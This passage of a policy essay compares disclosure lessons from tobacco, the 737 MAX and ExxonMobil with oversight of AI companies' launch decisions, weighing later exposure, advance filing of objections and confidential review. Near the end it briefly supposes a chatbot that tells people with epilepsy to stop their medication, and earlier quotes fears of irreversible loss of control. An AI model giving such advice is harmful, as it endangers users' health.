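Smoking harms people gradually, so even documents that emerged after 45 years could help future smokers. The 737 MAX is an intermediate case. Its two crashes were less than 19 weeks apart, and only exposure in that time could have helped the passengers on the second plane. Prosecutors received Mark Forkner's messages about MCAS during those weeks, but the public did not see them until seven months after the second crash. Publishing them immediately might not have grounded the plane, but an investigation does little to protect passengers while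 prosecutors keep its evidence private.

An AI disaster could be sudden. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint against OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand the signs they had seen in May, so outsiders probably would not have recognized a leak that month as a warning.

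That attack ended, and the damage could largely be repaired, but some decisions cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They may be wrong, but if they are right, documents released afterwards could help people assign blame but would come too late to prevent the harm.

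Defenders of exposure can reply that it works through deterrence. An executive who expects to explain a decision under oath, even years later, may take a warning more seriously. This is a good reply for harms that a company can survive and pay for, but it is weaker when the damages would exceed everything the company owns or when exposure is long delayed. For example, an executive who approved a Reynolds advertisement in 1954 had little reason to fear a document release in 1998.

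### What California took from tobacco

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, also draws on the history of tobacco. Bommasani and colleagues recount that cigarette companies concealed their own research findings and lobbied against stronger warnings, and that in 1966 they had to print only a single cautious line on each packet. The later settlement with the states cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more in its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require disclosure early and have independent experts check it, rather than wait for lawsuits to force it.

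They also say they do not mean to suggest that AI developers share the tobacco companies' motives or that AI will follow the same path. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it is not yet clear whether accountability will follow. Some people who commented on a draft wanted to go further, objecting that AI companies had been much more cooperative than tobacco or fossil fuel companies, for example by publishing safety reports and inviting outsiders to attack their models.

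The difference in motives matters much more for blame than for access to records. Boeing's engineers apparently believed their wrong answers about MCAS, but investigators still needed the emails to learn what had happened. The precedents apply wherever a company knows more than outsiders about a danger and profits from going ahead.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so unlike the cigarette makers, it can hardly claim that nobody foresaw one. But a public warning that AI may help hackers does not reveal whether an engineer reported a hole in a particular test environment, or who decided to keep testing. People who hear every week that AI is dangerous may even stop noticing when someone reports a specific fault.

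ExxonMobil, another of the California study's examples, may be a closer precedent for AI than tobacco is. The company's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Like many warnings about advanced AI, theirs were predictions of harm that had mostly not happened yet. A court can check an old prediction against what happened, but by then the prediction has lost most of its value.

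### Exposure, advance filing or confidentiality

People who accept this history can still disagree about whether to keep relying on exposure after the event. This approach puts no burden on the many launches that turn out well, and employees tend to write more frankly to each other than for a regulator. A trial also lets the company challenge the evidence. But Bommasani and colleagues describe litigation as "inherently reactive and piecemeal".

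A second option is to make companies record objections, and their reasons for launching, before the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues set out what such a record should contain: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could still be reversed, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objectors. If the decision-maker overrode a warning, the record would show who they were and whether they had given a reason.

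In the hypothetical launch of an email assistant, this would solve the problem of the missing message, because the record would have to contain the engineer's report on the filter and the head of product's reason for going ahead. Unlike most leaks and lawsuits, the record would also cover launches that caused no harm.

Existing rules only partly address overridden safety warnings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require companies to give their reasons for proceeding with deployment. One of these, the EU's Code of Practice, also calls for an explanation of how the company reached the decision. But its list of what a safety report must contain does not include employees' objections, so a developer could file a persuasive justification without mentioning that its own testers disagreed.

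Filing has its own problems. Employees might object to every launch to protect themselves, which would bury the specific warnings among vague ones. Executives might choose the decision that is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The supervisor might read a warning and do nothing. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power. *Who Can Say No?* discloses that three of its four authors have an interest in the idea because they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

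Having a formal channel for objections also doesn't guarantee that employees will use it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends official dissent channels like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where employees can formally report potential safety failures. But it adds that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation.

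The third option is to keep internal debate private. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining itself closely, because it may have to disclose what it finds. Meta's restrictions on its research after Haugen's leak suggest that this happens in practice. An engineer who expects an email to end up in a newspaper may not send it, and then the executive who could have stopped the launch never hears of the problem.

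Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and give sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. That answers much of the objection, since the fear is mostly of headlines and lawsuits. Some fear would remain, because a regulator can penalise a company and a court may later order the details disclosed. Complete privacy has worked less well, though. Cigarette companies debated confidentially for decades, and in the best-documented cases the laboratory closed and the product stayed on sale.

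The case for filing beforehand is therefore strongest where a mistake would be very large or irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Those decisions are rare enough for a supervisor to read each file properly, and later exposure could not undo the harm. For an ordinary launch, the harm from discouraging frank messages may outweigh the benefit of another report. But a rule limited to catastrophes would not cover a chatbot that tells people with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine. The warning about it would stay in ordinary messages, and outsiders would still see it only after a leak or a lawsuit.
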